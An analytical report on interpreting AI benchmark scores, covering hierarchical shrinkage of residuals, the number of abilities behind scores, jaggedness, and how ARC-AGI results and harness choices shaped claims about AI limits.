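Strict grading has a similar effect. Krsteski and colleagues include a benchmark of 1,000 legal tasks with 60,187 separate checks, about 60 per task, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every check. If an agent passed each check 95% of the time, independently, it would complete only 0.95^60, or about 5%, of the tasks. A statistical model fitted only to that completion rate will rate the benchmark as extremely hard. When they rescored stored results, Krsteski and colleagues found that this kind of rule can produce a success rate near zero even for agents that pass many of the checks.

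Low predicted scores also leave little room for a negative residual. A model with a predicted score of 3% can fall at most 3 points short, even if it completely lacks the skill. For its subject indices, Epoch AI sensibly requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the subject. Benchmarks that many models partly solve are the best place to look for a specific weakness.

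### How much of a shortfall is real?

Suppose a model scores 30 points below its predicted score on a benchmark. Part of that shortfall may be bad luck with the particular questions. Shrinkage estimates the real part by combining the measured shortfall with the typical size of the differences between predicted and actual scores on the other benchmarks.

If the real residuals average zero, the best estimate is

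measured residual × S²/(S² + N²)

S is the standard deviation of the real residuals across benchmarks, and N is the standard deviation of the noise in this one score. With an S of 12 points, the results are:

| Noise | Questions that would give this much noise | Estimated real residual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | About 100 | 30 × 144/169 ≈ 26 points below | 35 to 17 below |
| 15 points | About 11 | 30 × 144/369 ≈ 12 points below | 30 below to 7 above |

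Most of the 30-point shortfall on the larger test is probably real. The best estimate for the smaller test is a shortfall of only 12 points, and there may be none.

Statisticians usually calculate this with a hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, which estimates S from the data along with the individual residuals. If the benchmarks differ no more than noise would explain, S is small and the estimates move almost all the way to the average. If the benchmarks differ a great deal, the estimates hardly move.

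Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a hierarchical model often makes the usual corrections unnecessary. A correction such as Bonferroni leaves the estimated gap at 30 points and widens the interval around it, while a hierarchical model changes the estimate itself. They also object that corrections protect against false alarms when the true effect is exactly zero, which they think is rare in social science. It's probably rare for AI benchmarks too, since no model is equally strong at everything. The useful questions are how large a difference is and whether it is a weakness or a strength.

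One example comes from experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in eight schools. The best result was a measured gain of 28 points, with a standard error of 15, and the worst was a loss of 3 points. Because the differences between schools were no larger than chance would produce, a hierarchical model moved these estimates closer together, to gains of 11 and 6 points.

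They then simulated 1,000 such experiments in which the schools' true effects differed slightly, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Uncorrected comparisons found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the experiments, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The hierarchical model found at least one in 5% of the experiments, and 89% of those it found had the right sign. When real differences are large, a hierarchical model can find more of them than a standard correction, as it did when Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across American states.

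The method assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, we have no reason to expect one benchmark's residual to be larger than another's. This assumption fails if someone built a benchmark by collecting questions that models got wrong, and the hierarchical model should then include that selection method as an explanatory variable.

The data must include every benchmark in the pool, not just the worst results. Suppose an AI model has no real gaps on 40 benchmarks, each with 15 points of noise. By luck alone, its three worst residuals will be about 32, 26 and 23 points below zero. When the data include all 40, the residuals vary no more than expected from noise, so a hierarchical model estimates every gap to be near zero. If a critic supplies only the worst three, they look consistent, and the hierarchical model estimates a shared shortfall of about 27 points, with a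 95% interval from 10 to 44. Pooling the results this way makes the critic's selection look like strong evidence of a real gap.

Shrinkage can also hide a real gap. If a model scores close to its predictions on nearly all benchmarks but truly falls 40 points short on one, an S of 5 and noise of 5 would shrink the estimated gap to 20 points. The best response is to collect more data on that skill, preferably from other benchmarks, because reducing the noise reduces the shrinkage.

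### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built these methods into software called HiBayES (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for results with several levels. A model may attempt each question several times, the questions belong to benchmarks, and the benchmarks belong to domains such as coding or reasoning. HiBayES estimates all the levels together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also slightly lowers the estimate for another.

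The researchers intend the framework for expensive tests of AI agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars and there may be fewer than 20 results per test. They say it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the quantities at once. As with any hierarchical model, estimating them together protects against selection only if testers include all the results.

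In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, because most of them were reasoning questions. HiBayES put the overall figure about halfway between the two domains, which is a better summary if both matter equally.

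HiBayES is Bayesian, so its users must state in advance what values they consider plausible. In this example, the researchers assumed that the two domains would differ only slightly. With thousands of answers, the data overrode that assumption. With only 20 answers per domain, the assumption would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together and hidden a very large gap. Anyone using such a tool to argue that a model has no weakness should show that the result holds under other reasonable assumptions.

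Luettgau and colleagues also propose concluding that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule seems too generous. A model tested on ten questions might have an interval from 30% to 80%, which would contain the interval of almost any average model. The overlap would then show only that the testers knew little about the model with the wide interval.

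The framework helps more when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary describes tests on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where models always solved some tasks and never solved others. Ten failures on the same impossible task give much less information about a model than one failure on each of ten tasks. A statistical model that let success rates vary between tasks fitted the GAIA results better than one that did not.

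Similar methods have improved estimates elsewhere. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, compared older machine-learning programs and found that analysing all the datasets together gave more accurate estimates than averaging each dataset's results separately. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used a hierarchical model that groups similar prompts, and reduced the average error by 4% to 73% on tests of how well LLMs resist attacks.

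### Can the method predict a benchmark it has not seen?

Ability estimates can show that a score is surprisingly low only if they predict ordinary scores well. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on programs that control robots. It combined 395,092 trials of 44 programs on four simulated benchmarks, in which robot arms do things like stack bowls or put an apple in a drawer. It rated each program's ability and the difficulty of each of 212 test cases on the Elo scale used in chess. A program rated 400 points above a test case has an expected score of 91%.

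For each of the 25 programs that had taken at least two benchmarks, the researchers hid all its results on one of them, refitted the scale, and predicted the hidden average from the program's other benchmarks. They did this for all 61 possible cases. For comparison, they also guessed that each program would score the same as the average of the other programs on the same tasks. The table shows the average error in percentage points, and includes an equation like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

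| Hidden benchmark | Cases | Task-by-task scale | Rosetta-style equation | Average of other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 19 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 14 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 18.5 |
| LIBERO | 19 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| SimplerEnv | 9 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| All | 61 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 11.9 |

This is a harder test than hiding scattered scores, and both methods passed it. The 6.8 may be slightly too favorable, because Yang and colleagues used the same test to choose some of their settings. On LIBERO, where most programs score very high, the scale was only about a point better than the average.

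The predictions worked best between similar benchmarks. RoboDojo and RoboTwin 2.0 both use two robot arms, and scores on each predicted scores on the other well. LIBERO uses one arm, and predicting RoboTwin 2.0 scores from LIBERO alone gave an error of 12.9 points, worse than the 10.1 from using the other programs' average. A residual is therefore less trustworthy when the prediction comes from dissimilar benchmarks.

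The largest residuals show why a difference between actual and predicted scores needs interpreting. OpenVLA-OFT scored 97% on LIBERO, although the scale predicted 58%, because its developers had fine-tuned a version specifically for that benchmark. SmolVLA scored 67% on LIBERO against a prediction of 92%, and 50% on RoboTwin 2.0 against a prediction of 27%. With so few benchmarks, it's hard to say whether SmolVLA is unusually bad at LIBERO or unusually good at RoboTwin 2.0, because each result affects the prediction for the other.

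Yang and colleagues also make a tentative claim about the limits of LLMs. Three LLMs controlled robots through the same harness without robot training, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, ranked sixth of the 44 programs. The LLMs scored 12 points higher than the scale predicted on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, but 7 points lower on tasks that need precision and 9 points lower on long ones. They caution that three LLMs on one benchmark are too few for a firm conclusion.

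The study's LLM results were soon out of date. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for the top-ranked program in the study. Without task-by-task results, nobody outside the company can tell whether the weakness in precision remains.

Yang and colleagues also compared 69 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the scene was randomised. The randomised version was harder in every pair. On RoboTwin 2.0, the median increase in difficulty was 424 Elo points, enough to reduce an expected score of 50% to 8%. The programs clearly depended on familiar scenes. Residuals alone could not have shown this, because nearly all the programs shared the weakness.

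### Using the check on a limit claim

Someone who suspects that a model has a specific gap could hide its score on the relevant benchmark and predict that score from the model's other results. If the score were left in, a very bad result would lower the model's estimated ability and make the shortfall look smaller than it is. Other models' scores on the benchmark stay in the data because they are needed to estimate its difficulty.

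The next step is to compare the shortfall with the errors from other models and benchmarks. If the average error is 6.8 points, as in the robot study, a shortfall of 7 points is ordinary, while a shortfall of 20 is unusual for a benchmark chosen in advance. But if the errors follow a normal distribution, a critic who searches all 61 cases should expect the worst one to fall about 20 points short by chance. The critic therefore needs to check all the cases and show where the cited result ranks among them.

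If a claim is about LLMs in general, the ability scale can make its predictions about future models more precise. In the earlier example, where the best models scored 5%, a critic could predict that models with an ability of 3.5 will still score below 10%. A score near 50% would refute that prediction, unless developers had trained the models for the test. A score of 8% would support the critic, but a very shallow curve could also produce it.

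## Do benchmark scores reflect one ability or several?

A model that does well on nearly every benchmark sometimes does badly on an unusual one. If a single ability drives all benchmark scores, the model's other scores already show how able it is, so the low score is most likely due to bad luck, a broken test harness or a faulty answer key. If models have several separate abilities, the unusual benchmark may be the only one in the pool that needs a skill the model lacks, and the model's other scores are weak evidence about that skill. Whether there is one ability or several also affects how far to shrink a surprising score towards its predicted value.

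Researchers have found anywhere from one to five abilities behind LLM scores. They used different models, benchmarks and statistics, all of which affect the count.

### Good models tend to be good at everything

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One paragraph of the write-up gives the last two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

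Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies a standard from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. LLM benchmarks easily meet the first condition, with a correlation of 0.79, but only just meet the second, because benchmarks of different abilities still correlate at 0.68. If mathematics scores predict coding scores almost as well as they predict other mathematics scores, there is little reason to credit models with a distinct mathematical ability.

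Even with correlations of this size, a strong model can score unexpectedly low on some benchmarks. If scores follow a normal distribution, a model two standard deviations above average on one benchmark has about a 3% chance of scoring below average on a benchmark from another category. A critic with 40 such benchmarks should expect to find about one on which the model scores below average.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. If you gave running and spelling tests to children aged 5 to 15, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own data. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

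In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined 19 models' scores on five standard benchmarks and found that a single component explained 90% of the variation. To try to remove the effect of release date, Krakauer subtracted from each score what the model's release date would predict. A single component still explained 77% of the variation, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. The equivalent figure for human intelligence tests is typically 40% to 60%. Release date therefore doesn't fully explain why the scores correlate. But companies release small and large models at the same time, so this adjustment doesn't remove differences in model size.

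The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. The common component explained 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers specialising. Both figures are well above the roughly 58% that shuffled scores can reach by chance in such small samples, so the common component is real in both periods. But seven models per period are too few to be confident that it weakened.

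Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other, for example knowledge against code, because most correlations turn negative once the common component is removed. These negative correlations are largely an arithmetic result of removing that component. It weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of each model's five scores must sum to roughly zero. If these remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation will be about −1/4 whatever the models are like, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

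### General capability plus "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores. The benchmarks all had positive and fairly similar weights, so a model scores high on this component by doing well across the whole set.

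The second component was borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to video understanding, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes a single ability but acknowledges that, for this kind of reason, one number cannot fully describe a model.

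Burnham filled in each missing score with the average score of the five most similar models, which may make models look more alike than they are.

Burnham's main question is why one component captures so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all at once because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in either world.

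Burnham treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though they might buy such data even if training on one task greatly helped with others.

In the deep world, if every model fails a test, the next few generations should pass it without anyone working on it, unless the test itself is faulty. In the contingent world, models may keep failing the test for years and then pass soon after a developer decides to train for it. Their failure would show that they lack an ability, but they may lack it only because no developer has worked on it.

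### Evidence for more than one ability

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tests six possible structures on answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. Four are below. The first number measures how badly the structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. The second measures how well it predicts answers the researchers set aside, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

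| Assumed structure | Misfit to correlations | Prediction of held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, related to one another | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Only the last structure does well on both measures. A model's score seems to depend on both a general ability and something specific to the benchmark.

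That specific part may not be a skill, because all the questions in a benchmark also share a prompt, an answer format and a marking program. If the marking program misreads a model's answers, the model will appear to lack the ability for that benchmark. The analysis can't separate such an error from a real weakness. Hardy and colleagues also found that questions remained related in ways that none of their structures explained.

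Kearns used the same leaderboard, with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor, and Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size and is not a general ability. A new statistical model, which included size and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, split the dominant factor into three that accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

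However, Kearns also fitted the S-shaped version without size and got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). So the dominant factor split mainly because of the curve, not the adjustment for size. The three factors also become important at successively larger model sizes, which suggests that they partly reflect differences in task difficulty. I conclude from this work that the choice of curve can determine whether an analysis finds one ability or three.

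 The same caution applies to every count of abilities in this literature.

Some tests measure clearly different things. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The last was based on two benchmarks of harmful and health-related requests. Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they scored higher on some benchmarks and lower on another.

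One factor explained 47% of the variation in the safety data, close to the half that Burnham found, but it fitted the data badly. Three factors explained 77%. The size of the first factor is therefore weak evidence that benchmarks measure a single ability. These safety benchmarks mostly measure how developers have trained models to behave, so they don't show that reasoning and coding are separate abilities.

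An unusual test can also expose a weakness that ordinary benchmarks miss. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The best models matched or beat people on the text versions, but models did worse on image versions of the same kinds of puzzle.

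In the test of spatial working memory, which involves searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from images and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. The format made no significant difference for the 11 people who took this test. The models had a real weakness, but someone who saw only the image scores would probably have mistaken it for poor spatial working memory.

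### A model with four abilities

People and models find different things hard, so it is difficult to rank both on a single scale. Most people do very well on certain visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A September 2026 extension of Epoch's index therefore rates every test-taker on four abilities. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

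Each benchmark puts its own weight on the four abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The builders named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- Fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning
- Agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as software projects
- Legacy question answering, from older and mostly saturated tests

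This version predicted left-out scores far better than a single-ability version did. But the table of scores was only 6% full, and the average test-taker had about six scores for estimating four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the software converged on two different sets of abilities.

The builders added two reasonable assumptions: experts had to be at least as good as ordinary adults at everything, and each new model in a family was likely to be better than the last. All the runs then found the same four abilities, but with three abilities instead of four, they disagreed again.

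On scientific knowledge, the best models had passed every group of people. On fluid intelligence, they still trailed the experts, but six of the ten runs put them above the average person and four put them below. Both solutions fitted the scores equally well. The six-to-four split isn't a 60% probability, because the number of runs that reach a solution can depend on where they start. In September, someone could have cited this same analysis to claim either that AI had passed the average person at abstract puzzles or that it hadn't.

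The human scores are also thin. "Average" performance on one visual benchmark came from three volunteers.

People also appeared to outperform models on the older question-answering tests, but nobody had run the tests that define this ability on models newer than mid-2024. Models from that time already scored around 90% on most of them. The apparent weakness exists because developers stopped running tests their models had solved.

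The builders also made a version with one ability. It left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI, because a single scale can't fit both patterns. This selection still makes the models look better compared with people, because it removes the tests on which people have the largest lead. It also removes some of the best evidence that one scale isn't enough.

### Do the scales measure models or benchmark designers?

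All these analyses identify abilities from differences between models. The ADeLe Team, who developed a different way to profile models, point out that this, like using residuals, hides any ability that nearly all current models have or nearly all lack. The number of factors therefore has little bearing on a claim that LLMs in general lack some ability.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Benchmark designers know what current models can do, and developers train with known benchmarks in mind. Krakauer notes that human testing lacks this feedback loop. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, designers had good reason to build more tests of long reasoning. Progress in reasoning will raise scores more on a scale fitted to those tests than on one fitted to the older mix.

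Selection may even strengthen the general factor. If weak models beat strong ones on a new benchmark, it looks broken, and its builders may fix or drop it. The remaining benchmarks will then agree with existing rankings partly because builders changed or dropped the ones that didn't.

Combining many benchmarks removes these biases only if they are independent. Suppose that each of 20 benchmarks has an error due to its designers' choices, and that the errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another. The effective number of independent benchmarks is

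20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3

With the same correlation, a thousand benchmarks would be worth only about 3.3 independent ones. Adding benchmarks that the same community built for the same models soon stops helping.

The best reply is that ability estimates predict scores on benchmarks left out of the calculation, as they did in the robot study, which a purely arbitrary scale could not do. A bias that affects all models equally also leaves their order unchanged. These points are a good defence of using the scales to spot when one model does surprisingly badly, but a weaker defence of using them to judge what LLMs can do outside the kinds of task that designers like to build, because the left-out benchmarks come from the same designers.

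Psychologists have a stronger test, which compares the general factors from sets of intelligence tests built by separate groups. Those factors correlated above 0.95, according to research that Krakauer cites. AI researchers could do the same with two sets of benchmarks that share no designers or questions. The 0.84 agreement between Epoch's index and the ranking from agent benchmarks is only preliminary evidence, because those collections overlap.

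The ADeLe Team define 18 abilities in advance, rate how much of each ability a task demands, and find the level of demand at which a given model starts to fail. Because this method does not rely on differences between models, it can reveal an ability that every model lacks. It also changes the question from whether AI can reason to how demanding the reasoning can be before a model fails.

In tests on 15 models, none newer than early 2025, the method predicted success on individual questions from unfamiliar tasks fairly well, scoring 0.73 to 0.85 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The designers still have influence, because someone has to choose the 18 abilities. The team replies that the initial list matters little as long as researchers check it against predictions.

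### Is the uneven profile of AI real?

People often call AI "jagged" because it does some very hard things well and fails at some easy ones. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define jaggedness relative to human performance. For each task, they measure how many human standard deviations a model is above or below the human average, capping extreme values. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those results across tasks, so a model that was equally far above the human average on every task would have an index of 0.

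Their worked example uses only two tests:

| Model | Mathematics contest | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above | 1.02 below | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 0.91 |

By this measure the newer model is much smoother. But if someone had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on eight more mathematics contests with the same result, its index would have fallen from 1.50 to 0.90 without any change in the model. The choice of tests can therefore affect the index as much as a new generation of AI does.

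The comparison group matters too. Morris and colleagues compare models with the average of many people, and averaging hides the unevenness of individuals. If people's results on the two tests had a correlation of 0.3, about 12% of them would have a profile at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about 1% would match Gemini 2.5 Pro's. (The correlation is invented, and the human averages for the two tests come from different groups, so these figures are only illustrative.)

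AI performance is also uneven outside benchmarks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that seemed similar. This is useful evidence that users run into the problem, but the result also depends on task selection, because the experimenters deliberately picked a task they expected to be beyond the AI.

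*GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of how LLMs play 50 strategic games, measures unevenness more carefully. It predicts a model's strength at each game from the game's features and the model's results on the other games. Its unevenness score is the variation in the prediction errors, minus the part that luck would explain. When the researchers split the deals in each game into two random halves, Llama 3.3 70B was the most uneven of nine models in both, at 0.34 and 0.36, and Qwen 3.5 came second, at 0.18 and 0.16. Luck can't easily explain that consistency, but both halves used the same 50 games, so the result doesn't show that the models would be as uneven on games someone else had chosen.

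Current evidence supports a modest version of jaggedness. Models have strengths and weaknesses that persist after accounting for chance, such as the gap between their performance on text and on images. How jagged they are overall is mostly unknown, because nobody has a neutral set of tasks to measure it with.

A better study would start with a list of activities compiled without AI in mind, such as the US government catalogue of 232 work activities that Morris and colleagues mention. Researchers could draw activities at random, write several tasks for each, and give the same tasks to models and to individual people. If models were about as uneven across activities as individual people, much of the jaggedness in today's benchmarks would come from the choice of which tests to build. If models were far more uneven, and the same weak spots recurred on new tasks written by a second team, the jaggedness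 would be a property of the models themselves.

To tell the deep world from the contingent one, developers would need to train a model on one skill and measure how its other skills change. Outsiders can't easily do this. Burnham suggests that they instead test models on something unusual and see whether the scores follow general capability. But they would first need to know what the models had seen in training, which developers rarely disclose.

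## When has a single failed benchmark misled people about limits?

Burnham's idea of testing models on something unusual is close to what the AI researcher François Chollet has tried to do since 2019. His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that should be new to anyone who takes them. Models at first did very badly on each of the three versions, and people cited the low scores as evidence of what AI lacks. Models have now scored above 90% on all three.

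### The first two versions

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

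The four years of flat scores reflected a real weakness in LLMs that answer without a reasoning phase, but not a limit on what could be built on top of LLMs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that LLMs used this way still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. The o3 model added long reasoning before each answer, though it had also trained on the public practice tasks.

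ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids and made the rules harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's prize competition scored 24%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25%.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

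The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small games. On each turn, the player sees a picture of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to discover what the keys do, guess what counts as winning, and use what it learned on one level to get through the next. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge should help little.

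ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people attempting each. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this rule. The statement does not mean that a typical person can solve all of them, since a game could qualify even if eight of the ten people failed to finish it.

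The models' scores measure something else, which is how few actions they need. ARC Prize divides the number of actions a fairly typical successful person took on a level by the number the model took, then squares the result:

| Model's actions, relative to the human baseline | Credit for the level |
|---|---|
| Same number | 100% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Three times as many | 11% |
| Five times as many | 4% |

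ARC Prize stops an attempt once the model has used about five times as many actions as a person, and the model gets nothing for that level. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third. A model that finished only the first two levels of every such game, using twice as many actions as a person, would score 5%. If it finished every level of every game at that pace, it would score 25%.

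The slogan "humans 100%, AI below 1%" therefore compares two different quantities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the models' first scores were far below even 48%.

### From half a percent to 100%

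When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models at 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. In its paper, the foundation called ARC-AGI-3 the only unsaturated benchmark of general agentic intelligence that it knew of, which made it the natural choice for anyone who wanted to show what AI could not do.

In April, Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, told newspaper readers that an average, untrained person could solve all of the puzzles while the leading AI systems could not master any. "AI does not have general intelligence," Chollet said in the article. "What it has is a lot of different skills." Metz added that AI systems are not good at planning ahead or at tasks they have not seen before. The article ended with an economist's remark that the weak spots were disappearing, so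 it did not really predict permanent failure. But it presented the results of four models in one test set-up as a fact about the nature of AI.

To find the causes, ARC Prize staff then reviewed 160 recorded games along with the models' reasoning. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports three recurring problems, all of which seem to be defects of the models. The models noticed what a key did but failed to work out from that how the game worked. They mistook games for ones they knew, such as Breakout or Tetris. When they won a level, they often failed to apply the lesson to the next one.

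As late as 30 June, the best verified score was 1.5%, by Claude Opus 4.8, as Karten, in *Continual Harness*, notes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the number "scandalous" for a model that was otherwise so good. After that the scores rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
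| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December rows come from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December, as reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100%.

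Whether ARC-AGI-3 still counts as unsaturated depends on which of the two columns is used. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true in the provider's harness. In the standard harness, the leading models were still more than 30 points apart in December, and the best was well short of full marks. Someone who wanted a test that AI still fails could keep citing ARC-AGI-3 by quoting the left-hand column.

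### How much of the failure was the harness?

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that a model which had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. When they examined its attempts, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

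They switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The model and the games were the same, so the 25-point gain came entirely from elicitation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* soon compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 score appears to be from ARC Prize's semi-private games, which are kept secret except when ARC Prize sends them to a company's servers for testing. The scores don't support the comparison because the two sets are not equally hard. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

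In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both kinds of harness on the semi-private games. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
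|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |

The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best effort level in each column. At equal effort, the harness added between 36 and 60 points. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the small differences within the adapter column are not meaningful, but noise is unlikely to explain the 36-to-60-point gaps.

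More thinking helped a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. Thinking harder on each turn helps a model that has to work out the game again every time, but a model that remembers its conclusions doesn't need to. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. This fits OpenAI's explanation slightly poorly, because a model that isn't reasoning has little reasoning to preserve. Perhaps keeping the rest of the conversation in good order matters more than OpenAI thought.

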